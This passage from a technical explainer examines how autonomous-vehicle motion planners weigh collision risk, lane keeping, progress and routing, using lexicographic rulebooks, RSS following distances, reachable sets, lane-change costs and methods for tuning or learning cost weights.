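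If every pair of rules has a strict ranking, the comparison is lexicographic, like the order of words in a dictionary. The second rule matters only if there is a tie on the first. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) points out that a weighted sum is the opposite case, because it corresponds to putting all the rules on one level. Censi and colleagues let engineers mix the two in a rulebook by merging rules of equal rank into a single weighted sum.

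Their obstacle example has four trajectories and four rules:

| Trajectory | Stays blocked | Leaves the lane | Too close to the obstacle | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | yes | no | yes | shortest |
| b | no | no | yes | second shortest |
| c | no | yes | no | third shortest |
| d | no | yes | no | longest |

The rule against staying blocked ranks highest, and the preference for a short path ranks lowest. Lane keeping and clearance lie between them and are not ranked against each other. Trajectory a is then the worst, and c is better than d because it is shorter. Trajectory b is neither better nor worse than c or d, so the rulebook does not settle the choice between b and c. Trajectory b becomes the best if engineers rank lane keeping above clearance, and c becomes the best if they rank clearance higher. In tests for a Renault Zoe research car, the planner stayed in its lane when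 lane keeping ranked higher and crossed the lane boundary when clearance did.

Reordering rules can also change which vehicle the car hits. In another test, two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, both moving slowly towards the ego vehicle. The ego vehicle was doing 9.5 m/s and could brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², so it could not avoid both. When all collisions counted equally, it swerved into the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more room to slow down. When collisions that would be its fault ranked above those that others caused, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle there at a higher speed. This order protects the operator from liability but ranks blame above injury, and a planner that minimised a weighted sum of expected harm would not make the same choice. Censi and colleagues argue that public regulation, rather than engineers, should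 set such priorities.

### The double-parked van under a strict order

The three candidates at the double-parked van had collision probabilities of 0.0001 for waiting, 0.002 for crossing the line and 0.02 for squeezing past. If collision probability comes first in a strict order of priority, the car waits. It would also wait if crossing were only a millionth more dangerous than waiting, however long the van had been there, because the planner uses the second rule only to break ties on the first.

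The result changes if the planner has a tolerance and treats all probabilities below 0.005 as equal. Squeezing past is then eliminated, waiting and crossing tie, and the choice depends on the next rule. The car waits if that rule is "do not cross the line" and crosses if it is "do not stay blocked". The order of these two rules now determines the trade-off between progress and lane departure, as the weights did in the sum, but no amount of delay can make squeezing past acceptable.

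The same difficulty affects *Systems and Methods for Costing Autonomous Vehicle Maneuvers* (Subramanian, Kazemi and colleagues, 2022), a patent application from Uber's self-driving unit. Its planner keeps only the candidates with the lowest safety cost, then chooses the one with the lowest total cost. If safety costs vary continuously, one candidate will nearly always have the lowest, leaving nothing to choose between in the second step. That step is useful only if many safe candidates have exactly the same safety cost, such as zero. The application also describes software that checks whether each safety term outweighs any combination of secondary terms. The secondary terms can include stopping at stop signs as well as passenger comfort, so the protection depends on which rules the engineers classify as safety.

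In *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) build the tolerance into every rule by sorting violations into bands. Speeding by 0.5 or 1 km/h might fall into the same band, and speeding by 10 km/h into a higher one. Banding also allows weights to reproduce a strict order of rules, because suitable weights exist when the costs are whole numbers with known limits. With continuous costs, no set of weights can do this in general, because a small enough difference in the top rule can always be outweighed by a large difference in a lower one.

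In their example, a broken-down vehicle blocks the lane, and the order is collision, progress, lane. Collision has the values 0 and 1, progress has 0 to 6, and lane departure has 0 to 3. Packing these into one binary number amounts to this score:

score = 32 × collision + 4 × progress + lane

The lower two terms total at most 27, so they cannot outweigh a collision. Passing the vehicle and returning to the lane scores 5, passing without returning scores 7, staying in the lane with little progress scores 20, and colliding scores 48. The formula is again a weighted sum, but it follows the priorities exactly. An ordinary optimiser or a version of MPPI can minimise it.

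Without such a trick, lexicographic planners usually solve one optimisation problem per rule, each time holding the results for the more important rules fixed, so computing time grows with the number of rules. *Lexicographic Descent* (2024) compares this procedure with a gradient-based alternative on a rulebook of five rules. The two methods tied to within 0.001 on every rule in 117 of 150 scenarios of normal driving. Both satisfied all five rules in most scenarios, so these results are weak evidence of how well either method resolves conflicts between rules.

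### Whether strict priority is too rigid

A strict order forbids trades that most people would accept. With collision risk first and no tolerance, a car would brake hard or leave its lane to reduce a risk of two in a million to one in a million. It might never pull away from the kerb, since a parked car usually has a slightly lower risk than a moving one. *RAD-LAD* (2026) similarly argues that strict penalties hinder necessary evasive manoeuvres in PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner that does very well in standard simulated scenarios and badly in rare ones. That criticism comes from developers of a competing planner, who also note that PDM-Closed can't change lanes, so the penalties explain only part of its poor results.

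Tolerances answer much of this objection, but they again require someone to choose a number. In the van example, the planner treats crossing as equal to waiting, although crossing is twenty times as dangerous. A car that made ten such crossings a day, each with a collision probability of 0.002, would have a collision about every fifty days. A realistic tolerance would have to be thousands of times smaller. At that level, the planner's probabilities may not be accurate enough to put a candidate on the right side of the threshold, because a modest error in the predicted spread of a pedestrian's position can change the estimated collision probability fifteenfold.

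If the planner groups collision probabilities into bands, 0.0049 and 0.0051 can fall in different bands, while 0.0001 and 0.0049 count as equal. If it instead treats any two candidates within 0.005 of each other as equally safe, its preferences can form a cycle. Suppose three candidates have risks of 0.001, 0.005 and 0.009, and each riskier one makes more progress. The second beats the first on progress, the third beats the second on progress, and the first beats the third on risk. Bands avoid such cycles, which is a good reason to accept their abrupt edges.

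Partial orders also help by leaving doubtful rankings open. But the car can carry out only one trajectory, so a weight, a tie-break or a further ranking has to settle what the rulebook leaves open. Censi and colleagues expect developers to add rankings until the order is complete, but those rankings can be as wrong as weights. *ScenicRules* starts with a rulebook and swaps the priority of two rule groups whenever doing so improves agreement with human judgements of driving. The reordered rulebooks matched those judgements significantly better than the original.

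The objection is strongest against a long list in which every rule has its own rank. Hardly anyone wants comfort to count against a serious risk of collision, so the objection is much weaker against a few broad levels with tolerances between them and weights inside each. Large rulebooks would have to group their rules anyway. Censi and colleagues had about 15 rules in nuTonomy's production code in 2019, but estimated that the full rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would need about 200, in roughly a dozen priority groups.

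### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Some hard constraints are uncontroversial, such as limits on acceleration, steering and speed. Hajieghrary and colleagues make only these limits hard, and leave collisions and the road edge soft. Making "no collision" a hard constraint is more difficult, because whether a candidate trajectory leads to a collision depends on what other drivers do. Engineers have to specify which actions by others the car must be able to handle without colliding.

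Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye proposed in 2017, does this with a few worst-case assumptions. For a car following another, the model assumes that the car in front suddenly brakes as hard as it plausibly can. The following car takes a response time τ to react, and in the worst case is accelerating at a rate a during that time. It then brakes at a rate of at least b, while the car in front brakes at up to B. If the following car starts at speed v and the car in front at speed u, the distances are as follows:

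- during the response time, the following car covers vτ + ½aτ² and reaches a speed of v + aτ;
- while braking, it covers (v + aτ)² / 2b;
- the car in front covers u² / 2B before it stops.

The following car avoids a collision if the gap is at least the difference between these distances:

d_min = vτ + ½aτ² + (v + aτ)² / 2b − u² / 2B

If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The following car has a response time of 0.5 seconds, during which it accelerates at 2 m/s², and then brakes at 4 m/s², while the car in front brakes at 8 m/s². The minimum distance is 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40.4 metres, which is a gap of about two seconds.

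Most of this distance comes from assuming that the following car brakes only half as hard as the one in front. If the following car could reliably brake at 6 m/s², 22 metres would be enough. Assuming harder braking therefore lets the car follow more closely and fit into denser traffic, but makes the guarantee fail sooner on a wet road. The formula has no weights, but engineers choose between safety and progress when they set its parameters.

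If another driver cuts in 20 metres ahead at the same speed, no candidate can restore a 40-metre gap at once, so a rule that removed every candidate with a short gap would remove them all. RSS instead requires the car, after the response time, to brake at a rate of at least b until the gap is sufficient. In this case that takes about a second, because once the car has slowed to 16 m/s behind a car doing 20 m/s, the minimum distance is only 19.4 metres.

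The guarantee also depends on perception. If the car in front is doing 18 m/s but the software measures 20, the true minimum is 45.1 metres, and the check accepts a gap almost five metres too short. The software computes no minimum distance for a vehicle it doesn't detect. The model aims to ensure that a car following its rules doesn't cause a crash, but others may still crash into it. Censi and colleagues say that their rulebook, which gives top priority to avoiding at-fault collisions, fully captures this concept of responsibility.

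### Reachable sets

RSS uses a simple formula for each kind of encounter. A reachable set is more general, since it contains every state a vehicle could be in at a given moment under stated assumptions. If the set stays clear of obstacles throughout the planning horizon, so does the vehicle, provided the assumptions hold.

Most sampling planners simulate a single motion for each candidate. The planner in *Online, Reachability-Aware, Sampling-Based Motion Planning* instead calculates a box of possible positions, headings and speeds at each moment. The box always contains the car's true state if disturbances, such as errors in estimating sideways slip, stay within known bounds. Any motion that leaves a box must pass through one of its faces, so the planner only has to calculate how fast each face can move outwards. This takes about twice the computation of simulating one trajectory. The planner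 discards every candidate it can't prove safe and picks the lowest-cost of the rest.

In the main test, a simulated racing car had to complete three laps from 30 starting states, with nine combinations of cost weights and two types of disturbance. That made 540 runs with the reachable sets and 540 without:

| | Finished | Crashed | Stalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without reachable sets | 44 | 141 | 355 |
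| With reachable sets | 504 | 26 | 10 |

Without reachable sets, 44 runs succeeded, all with the same one of the nine weight combinations. With reachable sets, between 161 and 172 of every 180 runs finished, regardless of the value of either weight. In this test, the reachable-set check largely removed the need to find the right weights. Neither a heavier penalty nor a new rule order removes that need.

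Crashes fell by 82 per cent across all runs. The published reduction of over 99 per cent excludes 25 runs that began so close to the track edge that the planner never found a safe candidate. The planner also drove a palm-sized model car for more than 35 laps without a crash, while cameras around the track measured its position very precisely.

Neither test included other road users, whose reachable sets grow quickly. In two seconds, someone walking at 1.5 m/s can reach any point within 3 metres, which covers most of a lane if they start at the kerb. A planner that kept out of this whole area could hardly drive past a pavement with people on it. To let the car make progress, engineers have to exclude some physically possible movements, for example by assuming that pedestrians won't step out in front of a car that is too close to stop. The proof then holds only while people behave as assumed,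 so a proof that assumes lawful behaviour doesn't cover cases where somebody breaks the law.

### A stopping manoeuvre in reserve

The racing planner checks nothing beyond its planning horizon, and its developers suspect this caused the only crash that did not begin at the track edge. They leave a backup manoeuvre to future work.

The planner maintains such a backup by accepting a candidate only if the car could drive the first part, up to the next planning cycle, and then brake to a standstill without hitting anything. It stores that stopping manoeuvre. If the next cycle finds a new candidate with its own safe stop, the planner replaces the stored manoeuvre and the car drives on. Otherwise, the car carries out the stored manoeuvre. As long as the assumptions hold, the car always has a safe plan, even if the horizon is short. At 50 km/h, a car that begins braking at 6 m/s² after a tenth of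 a second needs about 17.5 metres of clear road to stop.

A stop can avoid everything ahead and still leave the car on a level crossing or in a motorway lane with a lorry close behind, so the check must include following traffic and rule out certain stopping places. Simply braking when the planner fails is less reliable than a checked stop. Hajieghrary and colleagues use gentle braking as a fallback in the 0.58 per cent of cases where their solver fails or misses its accuracy target. This helps with an obstacle far ahead but not with one a few metres away.

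Sometimes the car can stop safely but can't continue without breaking a rule. For these cases, Halder and colleagues propose that a remote operator or an automated verification system approve the plan that breaks the rules least. Without approval, the car carries out a fail-safe manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision. A remote operator has time to decide whether the car should pass a broken-down vehicle, but not how it should respond to a child running into the road.

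The hardest case arises when no candidate trajectory passes the check and the stored stop has also become unsafe, because another driver has done something the check's assumptions excluded. A pass-or-fail check cannot help the car choose here, since it rejects a glancing blow at 10 km/h and a head-on crash at 60 km/h alike. Censi and colleagues deliberately use no concept of infeasibility because the car must still choose the least bad outcome when every outcome is bad. A planner with hard limits therefore also needs to rank trajectories by expected harm when it cannot satisfy those limits.

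## Following the preferred route

Ranking trajectories by safety does not direct the vehicle to its destination, which usually lies kilometres beyond the planning horizon. A separate route search finds the way there and gives the trajectory planner the next stretch as a reference path or a sequence of lanes.

### Route search costs

The search treats the road network as a graph of segments joined at junctions, and gives each segment and each turn a cost. Dijkstra's algorithm, the standard method, works outwards from one end of the journey and always extends the lowest-cost partial route found so far. The patent *Route planning for an autonomous vehicle* lists properties that a map may store for each segment, such as its length, width and speed limit, and whether it is a bus lane or a dirt road.

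A route's cost should reflect how difficult it is to drive as well as how long it takes. Suppose one route takes six minutes and includes a left turn across fast traffic, while another takes seven minutes and avoids the turn. If engineers add a 90-second penalty for the turn, the first route has a cost of 450 seconds and the second 420, so the car takes the second. Engineers can add a similar penalty to motorways for a rider who dislikes them. Roads that the operator has not approved need a hard constraint, which the operator can impose by deleting them from the road graph.

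A search can also choose lanes. In *Probabilistic Autonomous Vehicle Routing and Navigation*, Meuleau (2015) treats each combination of road segments and lanes as a separate route and gives each action a probability distribution of costs instead of one fixed cost. NVIDIA's *Cost Function*, a documentation page for its DriveWorks development kit, explains how developers can supply their own cost for a lane-level search, using quantities such as lane length and the number of lane changes. In *Feasible lane routing*, a General Motors patent, Allan and Ghose (2019) pass a set of lane plans to the motion planner, which returns one of them with a trajectory. The final choice of lane can then depend on traffic that the route search could not predict.

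### How the route enters the trajectory cost

If the route supplies the reference path, the usual penalty for sideways offset already rewards following it. Look measured the benefit in the nuPlan simulator, where a lattice planner scored 90.0 out of 100 on one set of scenarios when it followed the centre line of the mapped route, and between 76.0 and 82.8 when it followed paths that the software searched for itself. Look attributes the lower scores to paths that cut corners through the oncoming lane.

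Many planners also measure progress along the route. In *Method for Using Lateral Motion to Optimize Trajectories for Autonomous Vehicles*, a patent from Uber's self-driving unit, Phillips, Bradley and colleagues (2022) describe a "distance reward" that a candidate trajectory loses if it stops well short of a stop line. They add a small cost for departing from the nominal path and a high one for leaving the lane. A reward for distance could also draw the car into a junction it can't clear, so they add a fixed cost to any candidate that ends in a junction behind a nearly stationary vehicle.

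Ye and colleagues train their planner with a weight of 2.5 on collisions, 1.5 on falling short of the route target and 0.8 on lane keeping. The lane-keeping cost is squared and uses the route's boundary, so being ten metres outside it adds 400 at that moment, before weighting. If the route turns off and the car drives straight on, the cost keeps rising until the router supplies a new route.

Other designs assign a cost to the lane the car is in. Prosecution Insights, a site that summarises patent examinations, reports a claim for a "lane ending cost", which depends on whether the car can continue along its lane to the desired endpoint. The planner adds this to the cost of each candidate trajectory.

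### Approaching a turn in the wrong lane

A goal-lane term should matter more as the turn gets closer. One simple formula is:

C_turn = 1 − exp(−offset / distance to the turn)

If the car is two lanes, or 7 metres, from the lane it needs, the term is about 0.02 at 400 metres from the turn, 0.13 at 50 metres and 0.50 at 10 metres. This looks sensible, since the term has little effect far from the turn and a strong effect close to it.

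The trouble is that finding a gap takes distance. Jones, Haas-Heger and van den Berg (2022), in *Lane-Level Route Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, work at the driverless-delivery company Nuro and model this directly. They assume that a car that keeps trying makes an average of α successful lane changes per metre. The chance of completing one change within ℓ metres is then:

f(ℓ) = 1 − exp(−αℓ)

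This is the only formula that gives the same answer however the engineers divide the road into pieces. If a car needs two lane changes and starts trying at distance d before the turn, the formula implies that it misses the turn with probability exp(−αd)(1 + αd). The table uses α = 0.01, one of the settings in their experiments, which means one successful lane change per 100 metres on average.

| Distance to the turn | Lane-change term | Chance of missing the turn |
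|---|---|---|
| 400 m | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| 200 m | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| 50 m | 0.13 | 0.91 |
| 10 m | 0.50 | over 0.99 |

At 200 metres from the turn, a car that has not started to move over has a 41 per cent chance of missing it, but the term has barely risen. Most of the incentive to change lanes comes in the last 50 metres, when the manoeuvre is hardest. At 50 km/h the car covers those 50 metres in 3.6 seconds. Crossing two lanes in that time takes a peak sideways acceleration of about 3 m/s², compared with about 1 m/s² over six seconds.

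The weights then determine how much collision risk the planner accepts. Suppose the term has a weight of 20 and collision probability keeps its weight of 1,000 from the double-parked van example. Reaching the correct lane removes the term, so at 400 metres the planner would accept an extra collision probability of about 1 in 2,900 to do so. At 50 metres it would accept 1 in 380, and at 10 metres 1 in 100. A car at normal speed can't cross two lanes in 10 metres, but one moving slowly in dense traffic can edge its front into the next lane.

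If there is no gap to merge into, the route term can make the car stop in a lane of moving traffic. Each metre of progress is worth 0.2 in the van example. If progress counts only along the route, driving past the turn adds no progress, and the total of the route and progress terms is lowest when the car stops about 23 metres before the turn. Stopping there risks a collision from behind, which neither term includes.

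### What a missed turn costs

A human driver who can't get across usually carries on and takes the next exit. Wang, Ramezani and Levinson (2024), in *How mandatory are ‘Mandatory’ lane changes?*, worked out what this costs on a freeway. The average extra distance in their model is:

D = d + (11C / 32√λ) · (1 − v_s / v_f)

Here d is the distance between exits, C is the ratio of street distance to straight-line distance, λ is the number of exits per unit of area, and v_s and v_f are the speeds on streets and on the freeway. The first part is the extra freeway driving. The second is the extra street driving, which is small because some drivers end up at an exit nearer to their destination than the one they missed.

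With exits 2 kilometres apart, one exit per 10 square kilometres, C = 1.3, and speeds of 50 and 100 km/h, the detour is about 2.7 kilometres and takes two minutes. The formula treats exits as points scattered at random over the region, although real exits lie along freeways. But Wang and colleagues checked it against simulated trips in the 50 largest US metropolitan areas and analysed recorded journeys around Minneapolis and St Paul. In both the model and the recorded journeys, the detour typically adds minutes and kilometres to a trip.

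The cost of missing a turn therefore has a limit, provided the router can supply another route. A better-founded goal-lane term is the chance of missing the turn multiplied by the cost of the detour. With a two-minute detour and the chances in the table, the term for a car in the wrong lane is 11 seconds at 400 metres and 49 seconds at 200 metres, and it never exceeds two minutes. It rises much earlier than the exponential term, while changing lanes is still easy, and then levels off. Once the car is past the turn, the new route has its own goal lane and the old term disappears.

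However, a limit that is too high gives no protection. With the weights from the van example, a detour of 2.7 kilometres has a cost of 541, so the planner would accept a more than 50% chance of a collision to avoid it. If the engineers instead treated a collision as equivalent to 1,000 hours of delay, a two-minute detour would justify an extra collision probability of at most 1 in 30,000. A hard limit on risk would rule out dangerous lane changes regardless of the detour's cost.

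### How developers price lane changes

*Real-time lane change selection for autonomous vehicles* (Abrams and Dupre, 2022), a Waymo patent, describes software that penalises hasty lane changes. The software places points along each lane, for example every 5 metres or every 2 seconds of travel, and pairs a point in the current lane with one further along in the target lane. Each pair is a possible lane change, and its cost is a sum of terms.

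- Time available: from 0, for a long and comfortable change of perhaps 40 seconds, to 5,000 for almost no time.
- Solid white line: up to 2,000.
- Starting the change inside an intersection: 2,000.

The software picks the pair with the lowest total. If the car needs two changes in a row, it can minimise their combined cost, because the best place for the first may leave no room for the second. Abrams and Dupre also suggest that the time cost could level off at about 100 instead of zero, since lane changes with no cost would tend to make the car switch back and forth.

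This scheme appropriately gives last-moment lane changes the highest cost. But if the parts of the cost are simply added, an unhurried change across a solid line inside an intersection has a cost of about 4,000, which is less than that of a legal change with no time left. The numbers are only examples, and the patent does not prove that Waymo's cars use them.

When a car fails to make a change, the software raises the cost of that pair of points so that the car favors other points next time. The increase might last 20 minutes if a delivery truck was in the way, or an hour if traffic was heavy. It can also be permanent, and the car can share it with the rest of the fleet.

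Jones and colleagues go further and calculate the expected cost of reaching the destination from every piece of every lane on the map. The difference in expected cost between two neighbouring lanes is the value of changing from one to the other. Where a missed lane change would leave no route, the cost would be infinite, so they add a "forced" lane change that always succeeds but carries a large extra cost. On a straight two-lane road, with the goal at the end of the other lane, being in the wrong lane adds the basic cost of a lane change plus exp(−αd)/α, where d is the distance to the goal. For α = 0.01, the second term equals the cost of driving 2 metres when the goal is 400 metres away, 61 metres when it is 50 metres away and 90 metres when it is 10 metres away.

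In one test on a real road map, the result depended heavily on α. At 0.01, the most likely route was 125 metres long and included one lane change. At 0.00128, the router avoided lane changes and sent the vehicle round an 859-metre loop of turns. If a forced lane change counts as 1/α metres of driving, as in Jones and colleagues' other experiments, the lower setting makes it equivalent to 781 metres, slightly more than the 734 metres that the loop adds. Both values of α are settings in a demonstration, not success rates measured in traffic. Jones and colleagues also warn that the shorter route isn't always better, because a longer one may leave more room to change lanes.

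The method is fast enough for a whole city. On a map of Mountain View with 666,292 pieces of lane, it took 0.38 seconds, compared with 1.7 seconds for a standard method. Across five maps it was between 2.5 and 4.5 times as fast. This speed depends on settling each piece of lane in one pass, which the algorithm can do only if a forced change costs at most 1/α, where driving costs one unit per metre. If a forced change costs more, the best policy may be to miss the turn, drive round the block and try again, as a careful driver often would. The fast algorithm can't represent that policy.

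The router plans at most one lane change per piece, so with 100-metre pieces it can't plan more than one in the last 100 metres. Ten-metre pieces solve this but can make the graph about ten times as large.

### The route as a constraint or a preference

If the lane sequence is a hard constraint, the car always stays on the route, but it has to stop if a fallen tree or a delivery van blocks the lane. If the sequence is only a preference, the car can go round the obstacle or take another road. When a road is completely blocked, the router also has to receive a report of the blockage and raise the cost of that segment, or it will keep sending the car back. This update is more important for a flooded road than for a congested one.

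The same choice arises when the car is waiting for a gap. Jones and colleagues describe a motion planner that treats forced lane changes as binding, so the car stops until traffic lets it in. Stopping makes the change harder because the car then needs a longer gap. Accelerating at 2 m/s² from a standstill, it takes seven seconds to reach 50 km/h, and in that time a car already doing 50 km/h travels 48 metres further. The gap must therefore be about 48 metres longer than if the car were moving at the speed of the traffic. They say it is often preferable to let the planner miss the change, since on real roads a vehicle can generally reach its destination from anywhere.

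NVIDIA's *Lane Planning* also treats part of the route as a preference. The first and last route points fix where the search begins and ends, but the points between them only influence its cost, so the best lane plan may skip some of them.

Wang and colleagues call a lane change "expedient" if its only purpose is to follow the route, and "mandatory" if the car can't do without it, such as when there is an obstacle ahead in its lane. The distinction holds for most city and freeway driving. It is weaker for a heavy truck if the next exit leads to a low bridge, or for any vehicle whose operator has approved only one road to the destination, because the detour after a missed lane change may be very long or not exist. It is therefore better to make permitted roads a hard constraint in the route search and treat the choice of lane as a preference.

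A preference can also leave the car going in circles. Abrams and Dupre give the example of a car in the inner lane of a traffic circle that can't reach the outer lane before its exit. If the costs never change, the car tries to change lanes at the same spot on every lap and may fail every time. Raising the cost after each failure makes it try somewhere else, or leave by another exit and find a new route from there. If the failed lane change was the only way to the destination, they suggest the car pull over, choose a new destination or ask for help.

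## Setting the weights: by hand, by search, from human driving and by request

The weights determine how much the route, risk and lane terms affect the car, and nearly all the weights in the examples so far are invented. For a real planner, engineers can adjust the weights by hand, let software search for a good set, or infer them from recorded driving or people's judgements. Some researchers also let the passenger change them during the ride.

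### Why only the ratios count

Doubling every weight doubles every candidate's cost, so the lowest-cost candidate stays the same. Six weights therefore amount to five independent choices, because engineers can fix one at 1 and set the others relative to it. MPPI is an exception. It averages its samples, so doubling every weight has the same effect as halving the temperature.

A weight's size also depends on the unit of its term. Engineers who switch a lane-departure term from metres to centimetres have to divide its weight by 100 to keep the same behaviour, or by 10,000 if the term is squared. The hand-tuned weights of Martinez-Baselga and colleagues include 300 for sideways deviation and 2.2 for speed. Because the two terms measure different quantities, this doesn't mean that lane keeping is 136 times as important as speed.

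*Tuning and Costs Analysis for a Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Said, Talj and colleagues, 2022) removes the units from each cost term by subtracting the lowest value among the candidate trajectories and dividing by the range, so that every term runs from 0 to 1. This makes the weights easier to compare, but the choice between two candidates can then depend on a third.

Suppose safety has a weight of 0.6 and lane keeping 0.4, and each cost is rescaled to run from 0 to 1 across the candidates. Candidate A has a safety cost of 0.2 and a lane cost of 1, while candidate B has a safety cost of 0.4 and a lane cost of 0. With only these two, the rescaled safety cost is 0 for A and 1 for B, so A totals 0.4, B totals 0.6, and the car takes A. If the planner also generates a dangerous candidate C, with a safety cost of 1 and a lane cost of 0.5, B's rescaled safety cost falls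 to 0.25 and its total to 0.15. A's total is still 0.4, so the car now takes B, even though B is less safe than A and neither has changed.

### Tuning by hand

Engineers who tune the weights by hand watch the car drive, usually in simulation, then change a weight and run the scene again. A change can have the opposite of its intended effect, and raising the weight on smoothness can make a swerve sharper. In one of the tests by Said and colleagues, a simulated Renault Zoe had to weave around two stationary obstacles 15 metres apart, one in each lane. Sideways acceleration exceeded 4 m/s² when the weight on smoothness was above 12 per cent of the total, or the weight on consistency with the previous plan was above 13 per cent. The smoothness term kept the car heading straight for the obstacle and the consistency term delayed the lane change, so the car had to swerve late.

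Said and colleagues tested 50 random sets of weights in several scenes. With all 50, the car got past two obstacles and overtook a slower vehicle. In a longer scene with a tight gap, 46 of the 50 runs finished. The four failures all had less than 10 per cent of the weight on sideways safety and more than 30 per cent on following the lane centre, which pulled the car towards an obstacle instead of the middle of the gap. With narrower ranges for the weights, every run finished.

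That success rate overstates the planner's performance, because Said and colleagues had already excluded weights that they knew gave unreasonable trajectories. They also tested the narrower ranges on the same scene where the failures had appeared. Hand-tuned weights depend on the scenes the tuner chose, so they may not suit a tight gap with a different shape.

Engineers can instead state which cost should outweigh which. The software that Subramanian and colleagues propose for checking priorities between cost terms can then find weights that satisfy every statement, using a linear program, a standard method for solving sets of inequalities. The software can repeat the priority check after each code change or each time the car starts, and disable autonomous driving if the check fails.

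The same idea works for particular manoeuvres. Suppose engineers want the car in the delivery-van table at the start to prefer crossing the line to waiting, and waiting to squeezing past. With weights of 1 on discomfort and 4 on delay, the car prefers waiting to squeezing past only if the risk weight is above 9.5. If they set the risk weight to 10, it prefers crossing the line to waiting only if the lane weight is below 4.5. Each new scene adds more inequalities. If no set of weights satisfies them all, the engineers need another cost term or different weights for different situations.

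### Searching for a better score

Software can also adjust the weights if engineers give it a score to improve. Trying every combination soon becomes impractical, since ten settings for each of five weights make 100,000 combinations, and each one needs a full set of test drives. Random search tries a random sample of combinations and keeps the one with the best score. Bayesian search uses the results so far to estimate how the score depends on the weights, then tries a combination that seems likely to score well or whose score is still very uncertain.

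Look tuned the cost weights and clearance margins of sixteen planners by random search. On nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives, it minimised the average distance from the human driver's trajectory plus the collision rate, over 120 training scenes. This target is itself a weighted sum. If the collision rate is in per cent, one more collision per hundred plans counts as much as an extra metre of average distance from the human's trajectory. If the rate is a fraction, it counts as much as an extra centimetre. Engineers who tune against a score must still decide how much a collision matters or accept the score designer's choice.

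Look then copied the nuScenes weights unchanged to another simulator, in which the car starts at 1 m/s. Planners that used the distance-time search barely accelerated and covered little of the route, probably because nuScenes is an open-loop test. Each plan there starts from the recorded speed, so a planner that accelerates slowly never falls far behind. Some of the other planners drove well with their copied weights. An engineer could not have predicted from the tuning score alone which planners would work in the new simulator.

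### Learning the weights from human driving

In inverse reinforcement learning, engineers supply the cost terms and recordings of human drivers, and an algorithm searches for weights that make the recorded driving near-optimal. More than one set of weights can meet that condition. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) point out in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that weights of zero make every trajectory optimal, including the recorded ones. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) notes that infinitely many reward functions could explain the same behaviour.

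Ziebart and colleagues treat the driver's choice as partly random, with cheaper trajectories more probable. *Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (2022) applies their formula to a planner's candidates:

P_i = exp(−J_i) / Σ exp(−J_j)

P_i is the probability that the driver chooses candidate i, and the sum runs over all candidates j. (MPPI calculates its shares in the same way, with λ = 1.) Of the many distributions that would reproduce the drivers' average value for each cost term, this one has the maximum entropy. That means it is as evenly spread as those averages allow and adds no further preferences.

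The algorithm adjusts the weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each term, it compares the model's average with the human value:

new weight = old weight + α · (model's average − human value)

The step size α scales each update. If a term such as lane departure has a lower average in the drivers' data than in the model, its weight rises. The updates stop when the two averages match for every term.

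Take the delivery van again, with weights of 10, 3, 1 and 4 and costs of 4.3 for stopping, 4.5 for squeezing past and 3.4 for crossing the line. The model gives these a probability of 23, 19 and 57 per cent. Suppose the recorded driver stopped. With α = 1, one update gives the following:

| Term | Model's average | Recorded driver | Old weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.134 | 0 | 10 | 10.13 |
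| Lane departure | 0.345 | 0 | 3 | 3.34 |
| Discomfort | 0.204 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Delay | 0.310 | 1 | 4 | 3.31 |

The probability of stopping rises to 41 per cent, just below the 43 per cent for crossing. The weight on delay changes most, because this driver accepted a delay. But she may have stopped because she saw a motorcycle that the risk term missed. The update would be the same, so the car would learn to accept delays rather than to avoid risks.

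Ziebart and colleagues used the method to learn the route preferences of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh from over 100,000 miles of driving. They fixed the speed on interstates at 65 miles per hour, which let them express every learned cost in seconds. Each extra road segment, for example, added 1.4 seconds on top of its other costs. The learned costs correctly predicted 79 per cent of the distance of unseen trips, compared with 72 per cent for a model that assumed drivers take the fastest route.

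Huang, Wu and Lv (2020), in *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied inverse reinforcement learning to trajectories on US-101, a Los Angeles motorway. For each five-second scene, they generated about 30 candidates with different end speeds and lanes, and simulated how the cars behind would react. They learned a separate set of weights for each of 100 drivers, using 35 scenes for training and 15 for testing. On average, the closest of the model's three most probable candidates ended 2.07 metres from the driver's real position. The distance was 2.68 metres with one set of weights for all drivers, and 4.50 metres with a pair of standard traffic models. However, the traffic models produced only one prediction per scene, so the comparison favours the learned weights.

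Learning can only set weights for the terms engineers include, so the choice of terms still matters. When Huang and colleagues removed the term for making other drivers brake, the error with shared weights rose from 2.68 to 3.41 metres.

They also fixed the collision weight by hand, at −10 in their reward, because this gave a more accurate model than learning it. The update rule suggests why. If the recorded drivers never crash, their collision value is always zero and the model's average is always slightly higher, so every update raises the penalty. Only regularization, which discourages large weights in general, would stop the rise, at a level unrelated to how bad the drivers think a crash is. Records of safe driving show that people avoid collisions, but not how much delay they would accept to avoid a given collision risk.

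### Inheriting bad habits

*Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving* (2020) states that recorded human driving is not necessarily optimal or even near-optimal. Drivers' random mistakes largely cancel out over many recordings, but their shared habits remain. For example, drivers on a motorway with a limit of 100 km/h might exceed it by 15 km/h on average. If the cost function has a term for excess speed, the method adjusts its weight until the model also speeds by 15 km/h on average. More data from the same drivers would not correct this.

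According to Ziebart and colleagues, matching averages guarantees that the model does as well as the human by the human's own standards, even if those standards are unknown. The guarantee applies equally if those standards include tailgating, so it does not ensure safe driving.

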